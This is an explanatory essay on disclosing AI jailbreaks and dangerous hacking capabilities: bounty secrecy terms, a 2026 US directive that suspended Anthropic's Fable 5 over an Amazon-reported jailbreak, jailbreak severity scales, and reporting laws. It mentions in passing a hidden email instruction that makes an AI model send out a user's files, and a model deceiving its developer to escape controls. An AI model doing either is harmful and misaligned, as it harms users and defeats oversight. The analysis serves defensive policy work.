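Linux kernel developers chose a compromise. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, considered AI-detected bugs "pretty much by definition not secret", Tom's Hardware reported. Under the kernel's rules, people who find such a bug should now treat it as public but not publish the *reproducer*, the code or instructions that trigger it. Maintainers can ask for the reproducer privately. According to Coopersmith (2026), the developers of three widely used programs that look up internet addresses seemed to be thinking similarly.

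The reproducer corresponds to the exact prompt of a jailbreak, so AI developers could reasonably adopt the same division. But they have less reason to publish the rest immediately. Anyone can propose a fix for Linux because the code is public, but outsiders can't rewrite a classifier they have never seen. Early publication would bring a hosted model's developer more scrutiny but not many more people to work on the fix.

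### Agreements that outlast the fix

A software embargo has an end date, but the non-disclosure agreements in AI companies' private bounties may not. OpenAI says the agreement for its biology programme covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Anthropic's rule against disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside its programme without express consent. It is unclear whether a researcher may tell a second developer about a jailbreak. This is a serious gap if universal jailbreaks are "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs", as *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure, describes them.

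Some secrecy is justified. Participants in these bounties are trying to obtain weapons information, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that premature publication could cause serious harm. The argument for secrecy after a fix is also stronger for jailbreaks than for software, because a blocked prompt may still work on another company's model or show an attacker how to write a variant that works on the original model.

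But this argument only justifies withholding the prompt and the output. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the current terms protect developers' reputations more than they protect the public, because neither governments nor customers can see how many serious jailbreaks there are or how quickly companies fix them. Katie Moussouris questioned why researchers would accept such terms just to report a company's flaws to it, perhaps without being paid. Some capable testers may already be staying away, and people who don't sign can still publish whatever they find, so the agreements bind those who were most willing to cooperate.

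The Linux kernel's security team can't sign NDAs because it isn't a formal body, and it won't publish a finder's report without the finder's permission. In the private AI bounties, by contrast, the developer decides whether the finder can publish. Anthropic says in its ordinary security bounty that it fully supports researchers' right to publish and will never try to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other organisations. But researchers must still wait for Anthropic's written confirmation before disclosing anything about a flaw they found in its systems.

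British officials have supported disclosure programmes for jailbreaks without settling how public they should be. In September 2025, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the AI Security Institute (AISI) published *From bugs to bypasses*, a post on adapting software disclosure to AI safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the agencies thought bounties could help keep safeguards effective after a model's release and encourage responsible disclosure. They wanted programmes to have a clear scope and reports that were easy to track and reproduce. They also warned that sorting through reports could be expensive, and that having a programme doesn't by itself make a model safer. The magazine's headline goes somewhat further than the agencies did, which listed how public such programmes should be among the questions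 for further research.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrower agreements that would still keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret. Researchers could describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the jailbreak or a reasonable period had passed, and they could tell governments and other affected developers immediately. Anthropic already accepts much of this for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, so the idea is evidently workable.

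The proposal doesn't say how long a reasonable period is. From January, Anthropic will generally give vendors 30 days to fix a critical flaw in their software, plus 14 more if they are making progress. It could accept the same limit for reports about its own models. If a weapons jailbreak still worked after 44 days, the finder could announce that the developer had not fixed it but would keep the prompt secret.

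## When should a government act on a jailbreak?

A finder can pressure a slow developer by threatening to publish, while a government can restrict the model itself. The US government first did so on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Officials had about a day to judge how serious the reported jailbreak was. They had no agreed method for doing so, and there was no rule for who should have told them about it.

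### How the report reached the White House

Anthropic considered its Mythos-class models too good at hacking for the general public, so it offered Mythos 5 only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Fable 5, the public version, had the same underlying model but much stronger safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release and the government had not objected.

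Relations between Anthropic and the US government were already poor. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk after a dispute over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance (Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*). The government had also approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. The National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite.

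Amazon's researchers reported their jailbreak to Anthropic, but it reached the government almost by accident. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, Axios reported. President Trump approved the decision to restrict access, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

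| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 11 June | Jassy tells Bessent about the jailbreak |
| 12 June, about 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's directive |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Both models are offline for all users |
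| 16 June | Talks in Washington reach an impasse |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public |

The directive, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get government approval before letting anyone abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, use either model. It warned of civil and criminal penalties. US export rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export (a "deemed export"), so the directive covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

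The partial restoration on 26 June covered only Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but Anthropic and the government knew exactly which organisations would use it. Fable 5 was restored only after Anthropic had a new classifier and the government's testers at CAISI had reviewed it. Lutnick then announced that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

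Anthropic promised the government early access to its most capable future models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a "fragile truce".

### How serious was the jailbreak?

The government published neither its letter nor its evidence, so its account comes mostly from unnamed officials. One told Axios that the government did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said the government would not have acted if the company had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, wrote that the issue was serious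 but "should be easily resolved".

The two sides even disagree about what happened that Friday. An official said the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 pm with a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat.

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a demonstration that had found "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and said that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. The statement did not mention that Fable 5 had also written code to exploit one of them. Anthropic acknowledged this on 30 June. By then, Anthropic had tried the same task on at least eight other models, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the much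 less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. All of them could write the same exploit.

Katie Moussouris, who reviewed the Amazon paper for Anthropic, wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. The researchers tested Fable 5 on open-source code with published flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. The test therefore showed that Fable 5 could find flaws somebody already knew about, which can help an attacker but is much less alarming than finding new ones.

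*'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that AI models had been finding bugs and writing exploits at superhuman levels since the previous year. Their letter is good evidence of what other AI tools could already do. But Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signatories hadn't read the paper, so the letter is no evidence about what Amazon found.

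Moussouris also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that trying would only make the model worse for defenders. She was half right, because Anthropic's new classifier blocked the technique almost completely but also blocked harmless debugging requests more often.

The comparison with other models is the best public evidence on severity. It comes from Anthropic, which had a lot to lose, but anyone with the Amazon paper and access to those models could repeat it. The government's strongest argument is that a small gap in the safeguards matters more when the model behind them is unusually dangerous. That is a sensible reason to repair the gap quickly. It would be a reason to withdraw the model if the technique had given users access to the abilities that made Mythos dangerous, but there is no public evidence that it did.

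Senator Mark Warner said the administration's open hostility towards Anthropic raised "serious questions" about whether objective national security concerns were driving the decision, CyberScoop reported. Kahn cites an unnamed source who suggested that Anthropic had made matters worse by consulting Moussouris, whom the administration considered a "radical Democrat". One anonymous remark doesn't prove much, but a reviewer's politics shouldn't affect a government's judgment of whether a jailbreak is dangerous.

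### Was the directive legal?

The most likely legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The Act lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activities that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has sent such "is-informed" letters fairly regularly to American companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China.

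Those letters usually concern particular customers, whereas the Fable 5 directive covered every foreign national in the world. Just Security called that breadth unprecedented. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the directive was on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress had not designed these powers for publicly accessible AI systems. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends it a request and gets an answer but never receives the model, so it isn't obvious that Anthropic has exported anything except the answer. The directive also raises a free speech question, because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

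The directive was also in tension with Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed ten days earlier. The order's section on advanced models states that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for releasing them (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The directive probably didn't breach the order, because this clause limits only what officials can do under that section, and the order leaves departments' other legal powers intact. In practice, though, Anthropic needed permission to offer its product. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that this was "a de-facto licensing regime", and an official said any future model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration.

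Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days, and no court seems to have ruled on these doubts. Developers still have to plan for another such directive. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises them to consider whether they need a way to check users' nationality. With one, Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 running for Americans. But nationality is a poor way to separate attackers from defenders. An American criminal could have continued using the jailbreak while a hospital's security team in Canada lost access.

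Export control may have been the only tool available. Just Security suggests that Commerce may be limited to private, one-off directives unless the government is willing to consider broader safety rules. Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to stop an unsafe release, but in its 12 June statement it asked for a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

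### How did the directive compare with the Zerologon order?

CISA's Emergency Directive 20-04 also required action on a security flaw within days, but it differed from the Fable 5 directive in nearly every other way.

| | Zerologon order, 2020 | Fable 5 directive, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Addressee | Federal agencies that used the flawed software | The company that made the model |
| Stated reasons | Five published reasons | National security, without specific details |
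| Fix at the time | Available for 38 days | None |
| Time allowed | About three days | 90 minutes by telephone, then immediate effect |
| Test of compliance | Every domain controller has the update or is off the network | No foreign national can use the models |
| Route to release | Install the update | Get Commerce's approval, with no published criteria |

The difference in who received the order is the easiest to defend. CISA told agencies to protect their own servers and did not tell Microsoft to withdraw Windows. Only the developer of a hosted model can change its safeguards, so an order has to go to the developer. But customers who have done nothing wrong then bear most of the disruption, and Anthropic said the model was available to hundreds of millions of people.

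The government's haste is harder to justify. When CISA issued its order, anyone could download a working Zerologon exploit. Amazon's technique was not public on 12 June, so the government could have kept it confidential and given Anthropic a week to fix the classifier. The technique was so simple that others might have found it by chance, but they could have got much the same help from one of the weaker models.

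Agencies under the Zerologon order knew from the first day what they had to do, but Anthropic had no such target. Officials initially told it to fix the jailbreak or remove the models, but according to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, the government later wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts think no current model can meet that standard. The fix that ended the standoff was a single filter aimed at one technique, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out.

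A directive closer to CISA's would have described the technique to Anthropic in writing and set a maximum success rate for it on an agreed set of tests. CAISI could have run the tests, and access could have returned automatically once the model passed. The government might still have set the limit too low, but Anthropic would have known what target it had to meet, and outsiders could have judged whether the limit was reasonable.

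### Anthropic's severity scale

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

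- *Capability gain* measures how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. It gets the top score of 4 if the model produces expert-level work, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- *Breadth* measures how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- *Ease of weaponization* measures how little effort and skill someone who has the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
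- *Discoverability* measures how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

Capability gain concerns knowledge of hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns knowledge of how to handle language models. A jailbreak would score high on the first and low on the second if it gave expert hackers a great deal of help but took hundreds of careful attempts by someone who understands models well.

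The assessor adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level. But if the capability gain is 0, the assessment stops there and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Assessors can raise the calculated level, for example if a narrow jailbreak has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw discovered in 2021 in Log4j, a free component that many programs use to keep records of their activity. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to record a particular line of text. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, which makes the capability gain large and the jailbreak severe. A jailbreak that produces the same output today is only CJS-0, because every vulnerability scanner already detects Log4Shell and the capability gain is therefore zero.

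The Amazon jailbreak would apparently get the same result. If eight other models could do what Fable 5 did, the capability gain was zero, and it would not matter that the jailbreak was simple or that Moussouris had by then described it publicly. This conclusion is reasonable, but Anthropic had been arguing for it since 12 June and wrote the scale afterwards. A critic could fairly object that the company made its own best argument the scale's first test.

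Because CJS measures capability gain against existing tools, its scores can also fall as the world becomes more dangerous. Suppose a competitor released a model as capable as Fable 5 with hardly any safeguards. Every jailbreak of Fable 5 would then have little or no capability gain, because attackers could get the same help elsewhere. The lower scores would correctly show that fixing Fable 5 no longer achieved much. But a government would also need to know how much harm attackers could do with all the models available to them, which CJS doesn't measure.

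### How other scales differ

CNAS proposed its own four axes on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. *Universality* is the range of requests a jailbreak works on, and *depth* is whether it keeps working beyond one exchange, in longer conversations or tasks the model carries out by itself. *Unlocks* is how dangerous the resulting content is, and *diffusion* is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak.

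CVSS, the usual severity score for software flaws, measures rather different things from Anthropic's scale, although Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the scale as explicitly modelled on CVSS.

| What the scale measures | Anthropic's CJS | CNAS | CVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain | Unlocks | Damage to the secrecy, integrity and availability of data and systems |
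| Range of uses | Breadth | Universality | No close equivalent |
| Length of task | Not a separate axis | Depth | No equivalent |
| Effort required | Ease of weaponization | Partly covered by diffusion | Complexity, prior access and any action needed from the victim |
| Availability of the technique | Discoverability | Diffusion | An optional adjustment to the base score |
| Effect of better public tools | Can reduce the score to zero | Can reduce unlocks | None on the base score |

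Log4Shell illustrates the last difference. Its CVSS base score was 10.0 in 2021 and is still 10.0, because an unpatched server is as easy to take over now as it was then. CVSS describes a flaw that a product's owner needs to fix, while CJS describes how much extra help a model gives an attacker, which depends on what else the attacker could use.

The depth axis is a useful addition because a jailbreak that gets one forbidden answer is much less worrying than one that keeps a model working for hours on breaking into a network. Anthropic's scale may capture some of this under breadth, since a technique that covers every step of an attack scores higher there, but CNAS assesses depth directly.

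Mozilla's 0DIN already uses a third kind of score to help decide which jailbreaks qualify for its bounty programme. The score in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* runs from 0 to 10 and works out as:

Score = 2.5V + 1.5M + 3S + 3D

V is the share of tested vendors whose models are vulnerable, and M is the share of tested models that are vulnerable. S reflects how well the jailbreak works across different subjects, and D reflects how dangerous its output is. All four run from 0 to 1. A jailbreak with an S and D of 1 that affected one of five vendors and one of ten models would score 0.5 + 0.15 + 3 + 3, or about 6.7. If it affected all five vendors and all ten models, it would score 10.

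A jailbreak that works on every company's models therefore scores higher at 0DIN but may score lower on Anthropic's scale because the attacker could get the same help from several models. A coordinator would want both scores, since 0DIN's is a better guide to how many companies need to hear of the jailbreak and Anthropic's to how much harm one company could prevent by fixing it.

None of these scales gives a level at which a government should take a model offline. CNAS says the response should match the risk and lists options, from patching the jailbreak to identity checks or cutting off public access, but it doesn't say which scores call for which options. It also suggests that the government could help protect likely targets, which would be useful even if attackers had already used the jailbreak. Software security has a more practical method called SSVC, which CERT/CC developed and CISA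 adapted. An organisation answers a few questions to reach a decision, ranging from "track" (keep an eye on the flaw) to "act" (fix it as soon as possible).

A government might first ask whether attackers could get equally good help without the jailbreak. If they could, withdrawing the model would achieve very little. It might then ask whether the developer could block the technique within a day or two with a crude filter that also refuses many harmless requests. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, so it could perhaps have done something similar with vulnerability research while it trained a better classifier. That would have annoyed programmers, but much less than losing the model. Withdrawal makes sense when a jailbreak gives attackers serious help that they can't get elsewhere and that even a crude filter can't block. The threshold should be lower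 for a jailbreak that reveals how to make a biological weapon, because nobody can take back the instructions once they are out.

### Who should do the grading?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale but object that developers currently grade jailbreaks of their own models, often by rules they keep secret. A developer that advertises how well its models resist attack has a reason to understate how serious a jailbreak is. The grades also aren't comparable across developers, since one company may put a flaw in its top category that another considers minor.

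Software vendors rate the severity of their own flaws too. Microsoft rated Badlock, and Samba and Microsoft gave Zerologon different scores. But once the details are public, other experts can check the rating, as Rapid7 and Red Hat did with Badlock. The exact prompt of a serious jailbreak may stay secret for good reason, which leaves outsiders with much less to check.

Anthropic's rule that assessors can only raise the calculated level offers some protection, but it doesn't help with the individual scores. An assessor who sets the capability gain at 0 ends the assessment, and that score depends on what counts as an existing tool. This leaves a lot of room for judgement, for example about whether a rival's model counts if an attacker has to jailbreak it first.

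Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish detailed grading rules and let finders appeal to an independent expert. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and it would have to count the decision in published statistics, so customers would notice if it overruled experts all the time. In the longer run, Barton-Cooper and Gleave would have their proposed clearinghouse do the grading.

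CNAS proposes that the government, through CAISI and the NSA, receive reports of new jailbreaks, reproduce them, try variants and test them on models from several developers before judging the risk. The agencies would also meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead. In June 2026, a few days of such testing would probably have shown, before Commerce restricted anything, that other models could do what Fable 5 had done.

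But a government can have its own reasons for exaggerating or playing down a jailbreak, as Warner's complaint suggests. The NSA, which CNAS would put in charge alongside CAISI, was reportedly pushing for controls on Anthropic before anyone had reported this jailbreak. An independent grader would therefore help developers as well as the public. Officials would have found Anthropic's comparison harder to dismiss if it had come from a body that neither side controlled.

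The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, proposed a CVSS-style system for rating jailbreaks in November 2026. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades capability gains, scope and how easily attackers can deploy a jailbreak. These criteria are close to Anthropic's axes, which is unsurprising because Anthropic belongs to the Forum, along with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A common scale is much more likely to be adopted with the Forum's backing than with Anthropic's alone. But the system is still a proposal, and it is unclear whether any developer has started grading jailbreaks with it or whether any government will base decisions on the results.

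### The June executive order and its clearinghouse

Ten days before the directive, Executive Order 14409 had set up two voluntary arrangements between the government and AI developers. The first is a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, led by the Treasury. Under the order, it coordinates the search for flaws so that organisations don't all scan the same software, confirms that the flaws are real, and helps to prioritise and distribute patches. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July (Mayer Brown, 2026) and said it had already begun taking in vulnerabilities from several industries (White House, 2026).

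Gold Eagle deals with flaws that AI might help find in ordinary software, and its launch announcement doesn't mention jailbreaks. If a jailbroken model discovered an unknown flaw in a bank's software, the flaw would belong in Gold Eagle, but it's not clear that the jailbreak would. The Amazon report would have given Gold Eagle little to act on, because the vulnerabilities in it were already known. Anthropic has promised to take part in the clearinghouse and, separately, to notify the government of significant jailbreaks.

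The other arrangement concerns new models. Officials use classified tests to judge whether a model is good enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA makes the final decision. Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House had finalised this testing framework by early August. Testing before release could reveal a jailbreak while it is still easy to fix. But Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and this did not prevent the dispute three days after it.

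### Must a developer report a jailbreak that has caused no harm?

A developer that finds a serious jailbreak and fixes it before anyone gets hurt generally doesn't have to tell a government about it. The main American and European rules are as follows:

| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline | Does a harmless jailbreak count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14409 | Nothing, because participation is voluntary | None | No |
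| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours | Probably not |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving the most capable models | Without undue delay | No |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, since 11 September 2026 | Vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents | 24 hours for a first warning | No |

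California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) has applied since January 2026. Under the law, critical safety incidents include injuries or deaths that result from somebody stealing a model's parameters or from a developer losing control of a model. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A jailbreak that helped a criminal steal $10 million would probably fall well below that threshold. The only kind of incident that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its own developer to escape controls, which doesn't cover a user jailbreaking the model.

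New York's RAISE Act gives large developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Amendments brought it closer to California's law, and it now seems unlikely to cover a jailbreak that nobody has used to cause harm. If an attack did happen, the shorter deadline might require a developer to report it before fully understanding how the attacker got past the safeguards.

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to someone's health or property, or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers must report these incidents "without undue delay", and the EU's voluntary code of practice, which several large developers have signed, sets deadlines of between 2 and 15 days, depending on the harm. The code also expects developers to update the safety report they give the EU's AI Office if new evidence seriously undermines it. A universal jailbreak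 for biological weapons might do that even if nobody had misused it, so the AI Office could learn of the jailbreak from the updated report. This is less certain than a duty to report the jailbreak itself, because the developer first has to decide that its earlier assessment no longer holds.

The Cyber Resilience Act is the closest to ordinary software disclosure. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send a first warning within 24 hours and fuller details within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix being available. If the Act had applied in 2017, makers of storage devices would have had 24 hours to warn the authorities after learning that criminals were using SambaCry against their products.

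The Act is a poor fit for jailbreaks. It covers devices and software sold in the EU and the remote services those products need to work, so an AI chatbot that people use only through a website may fall outside it. The exploitation must also happen in a system without the owner's permission. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot through a paid account has broken the developer's rules, but it is doubtful that this counts as breaking into a system. A hidden instruction in an email that makes someone's AI assistant send out their files meets the condition much more clearly.

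Requiring developers to report every jailbreak would be a mistake. FAR.AI's testers found hundreds that worked on a single model, and officials who received them all would have trouble spotting the few that mattered. A severity scale could set the threshold. For example, developers might have to report any jailbreak at CJS-3 or above confidentially to CAISI, or its equivalent elsewhere, within 72 hours. The duty should apply even if the developer has fixed the jailbreak, because another company's model may have the same weakness. In June 2026, the government heard about the Fable 5 jailbreak only because Jassy and other executives could reach senior officials by phone.

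## How can a dangerous capability be disclosed when there is nothing to patch?

A developer can strengthen a safeguard that a jailbreak got past, but when the problem is a dangerous capability, there is no similar flaw to repair because the model is working as built.

When there is nothing to patch, two remedies remain. The developer can restrict who uses the capability, or other people can strengthen whatever an attacker would use it against. Restricting access works quickly, but it stops helping once another company's model has the same capability. Strengthening the targets gives longer protection, but the developer doesn't own most of them.

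The software vendor's role therefore falls to many people and organisations. For a model that is good at hacking, these include the maintainers of every program it could attack and the organisations that run those programs. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, by O'Brien and colleagues, calls them defenders, a group that also includes government agencies, computing providers and other AI companies. A private warning gives defenders time only if attackers don't know that the capability exists or can't get access to a model that has it.

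### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

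Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders first. The 11 launch partners were mostly large American technology companies, such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, along with the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It also promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

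| Date in 2026 | Who could use the restricted models |
|---|---|
| 7 April | 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries |
| August | More defenders, partly through security companies' products |
| 6 October | Applicants who pass the checks for one of three access tiers |

The June group included providers of power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), for most of the new partners, a major attack on that partner alone could affect more than 100 million people. The August expansion applied to the newer Mythos 5. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) also describes a $35 million fund of usage credits for fixing open-source software.

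OpenAI later took a similar approach. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI would limit the release of GPT-6 Astra because of the model's hacking ability. OpenAI offers a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra only to approved security users, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

### Is early access like warning the Linux distributors?

Glasswing resembles the private list where Linux distributors learn of a Samba flaw before the public. In both cases, a small group gets a head start because many other people depend on its software. But the distributors receive a report of one flaw, often with a fix, while Glasswing's partners received a tool for finding flaws that nobody had listed yet.

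| | Advance notice of a Samba flaw | Early access to Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| What recipients get | Details of one flaw, often with a fix | A model that can find many flaws |
| What they have to do | Test and package the fix | Find the flaws, then write and release the fixes |
| How long the head start lasts | At most 14 days | Until similar models are widely available |
| What a leak could expose | One flaw | Unfixed flaws in many products, or the model itself |

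When a distributor releases a fix, all its customers benefit, and Glasswing works the same way. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, so people who use the browser benefit without needing access themselves. But a hospital that runs software written by its own staff doesn't benefit in this way unless somebody checks that software too.

Anthropic also had little control over how long the head start would last. In June, the company expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and OpenAI already had one. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good at cyberattacks as Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI had also bypassed GPT-5.5's safeguards.

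Open-weight models were further behind. In July, The Decoder reported that they trailed the leading closed models by about seven months in AISI's simulation of a 32-step network attack. If that lag held, they would match Mythos Preview's April performance around November. This is a rough estimate, because AISI cautioned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would reproduce the most recent jumps. Defenders could still count on months at most, a short time to find and fix decades of mistakes.

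### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Its models produce candidate flaws, and outside security firms try to reproduce them, judge how serious they are and write a report for the maintainers. Anthropic also sends some findings directly to maintainers without this check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. The May figures below come from Anthropic's dashboard as quoted by Openwall (2026) and from the 22 May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Later figures come from Anthropic's dashboard (2026), which includes findings by other Claude models.

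| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws fixed | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog tripled even though the share of fixed flaws doubled. Over those 164 days, maintainers received about 21 reports a day from Anthropic and fixed about three. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic sent nothing more. The backlog may be somewhat smaller than it appears, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it and some of 3,225 reports may be false alarms.

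Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) criticised the low number of patches in the May figures and Anthropic's refusal to release details. Anthropic's explanations were that most reports were still within the 90 days its policy allowed, that it was probably missing some patches, and that maintainers were overloaded. The 90 days have since passed for the reports it had sent by 22 May. Even if all 629 known fixes were for those reports, 967 of the 1,596 would still have had no known fix more than five months later. Overload is therefore probably a large part of the reason.

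Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly, but confirmed flaws are also dangerous while they go unreported. By November, the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, and 1,862 of them had gone to maintainers. Some of the remaining 4,147 were duplicates or flaws that maintainers would never fix, but others were real flaws that Anthropic had not yet had the capacity to report. Disclosure deadlines don't help with unreported flaws, because the countdown starts only when the maintainer gets the report.

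Other people may find the same flaws in the meantime. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software vulnerabilities, found 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck could check this because Anthropic publishes a *hash* of each finding, a short code calculated from its details. The hash doesn't reveal the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that Anthropic hasn't changed them. This partly answers Schneier's complaint about having to trust Anthropic, although outsiders still can't judge the findings that remain secret.

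Anthropic is responsible for only part of the load on maintainers. Epoch AI counted serious flaws published by 21 major organisations, and the June 2026 total was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before the Mythos announcement. Greater interest in looking for bugs may explain part of the increase. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the head of Britain's NCSC as saying that the Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand flaws in October.

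Sending a proposed fix with the report may help. The security firm Trail of Bits looks for open-source bugs and lists proposed fixes alongside its reports. Maintainers have accepted fixes for 466 of its 2,036 potential bugs, or 23 per cent, compared with Anthropic's 12 per cent. The two efforts cover different programs and bugs, so the comparison is only suggestive. Somebody who understands the program still has to check each fix, and usage credits don't pay for that person's time.

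A fix in the code also has to reach users. In February, a member of the open-source security mailing list archived by Openwall (2026) looked up the fixes for some of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had found early on. The fix for Ghostscript, a program for processing documents, was in the public code but not in any release, so an attacker could study it before ordinary users had anything to install.

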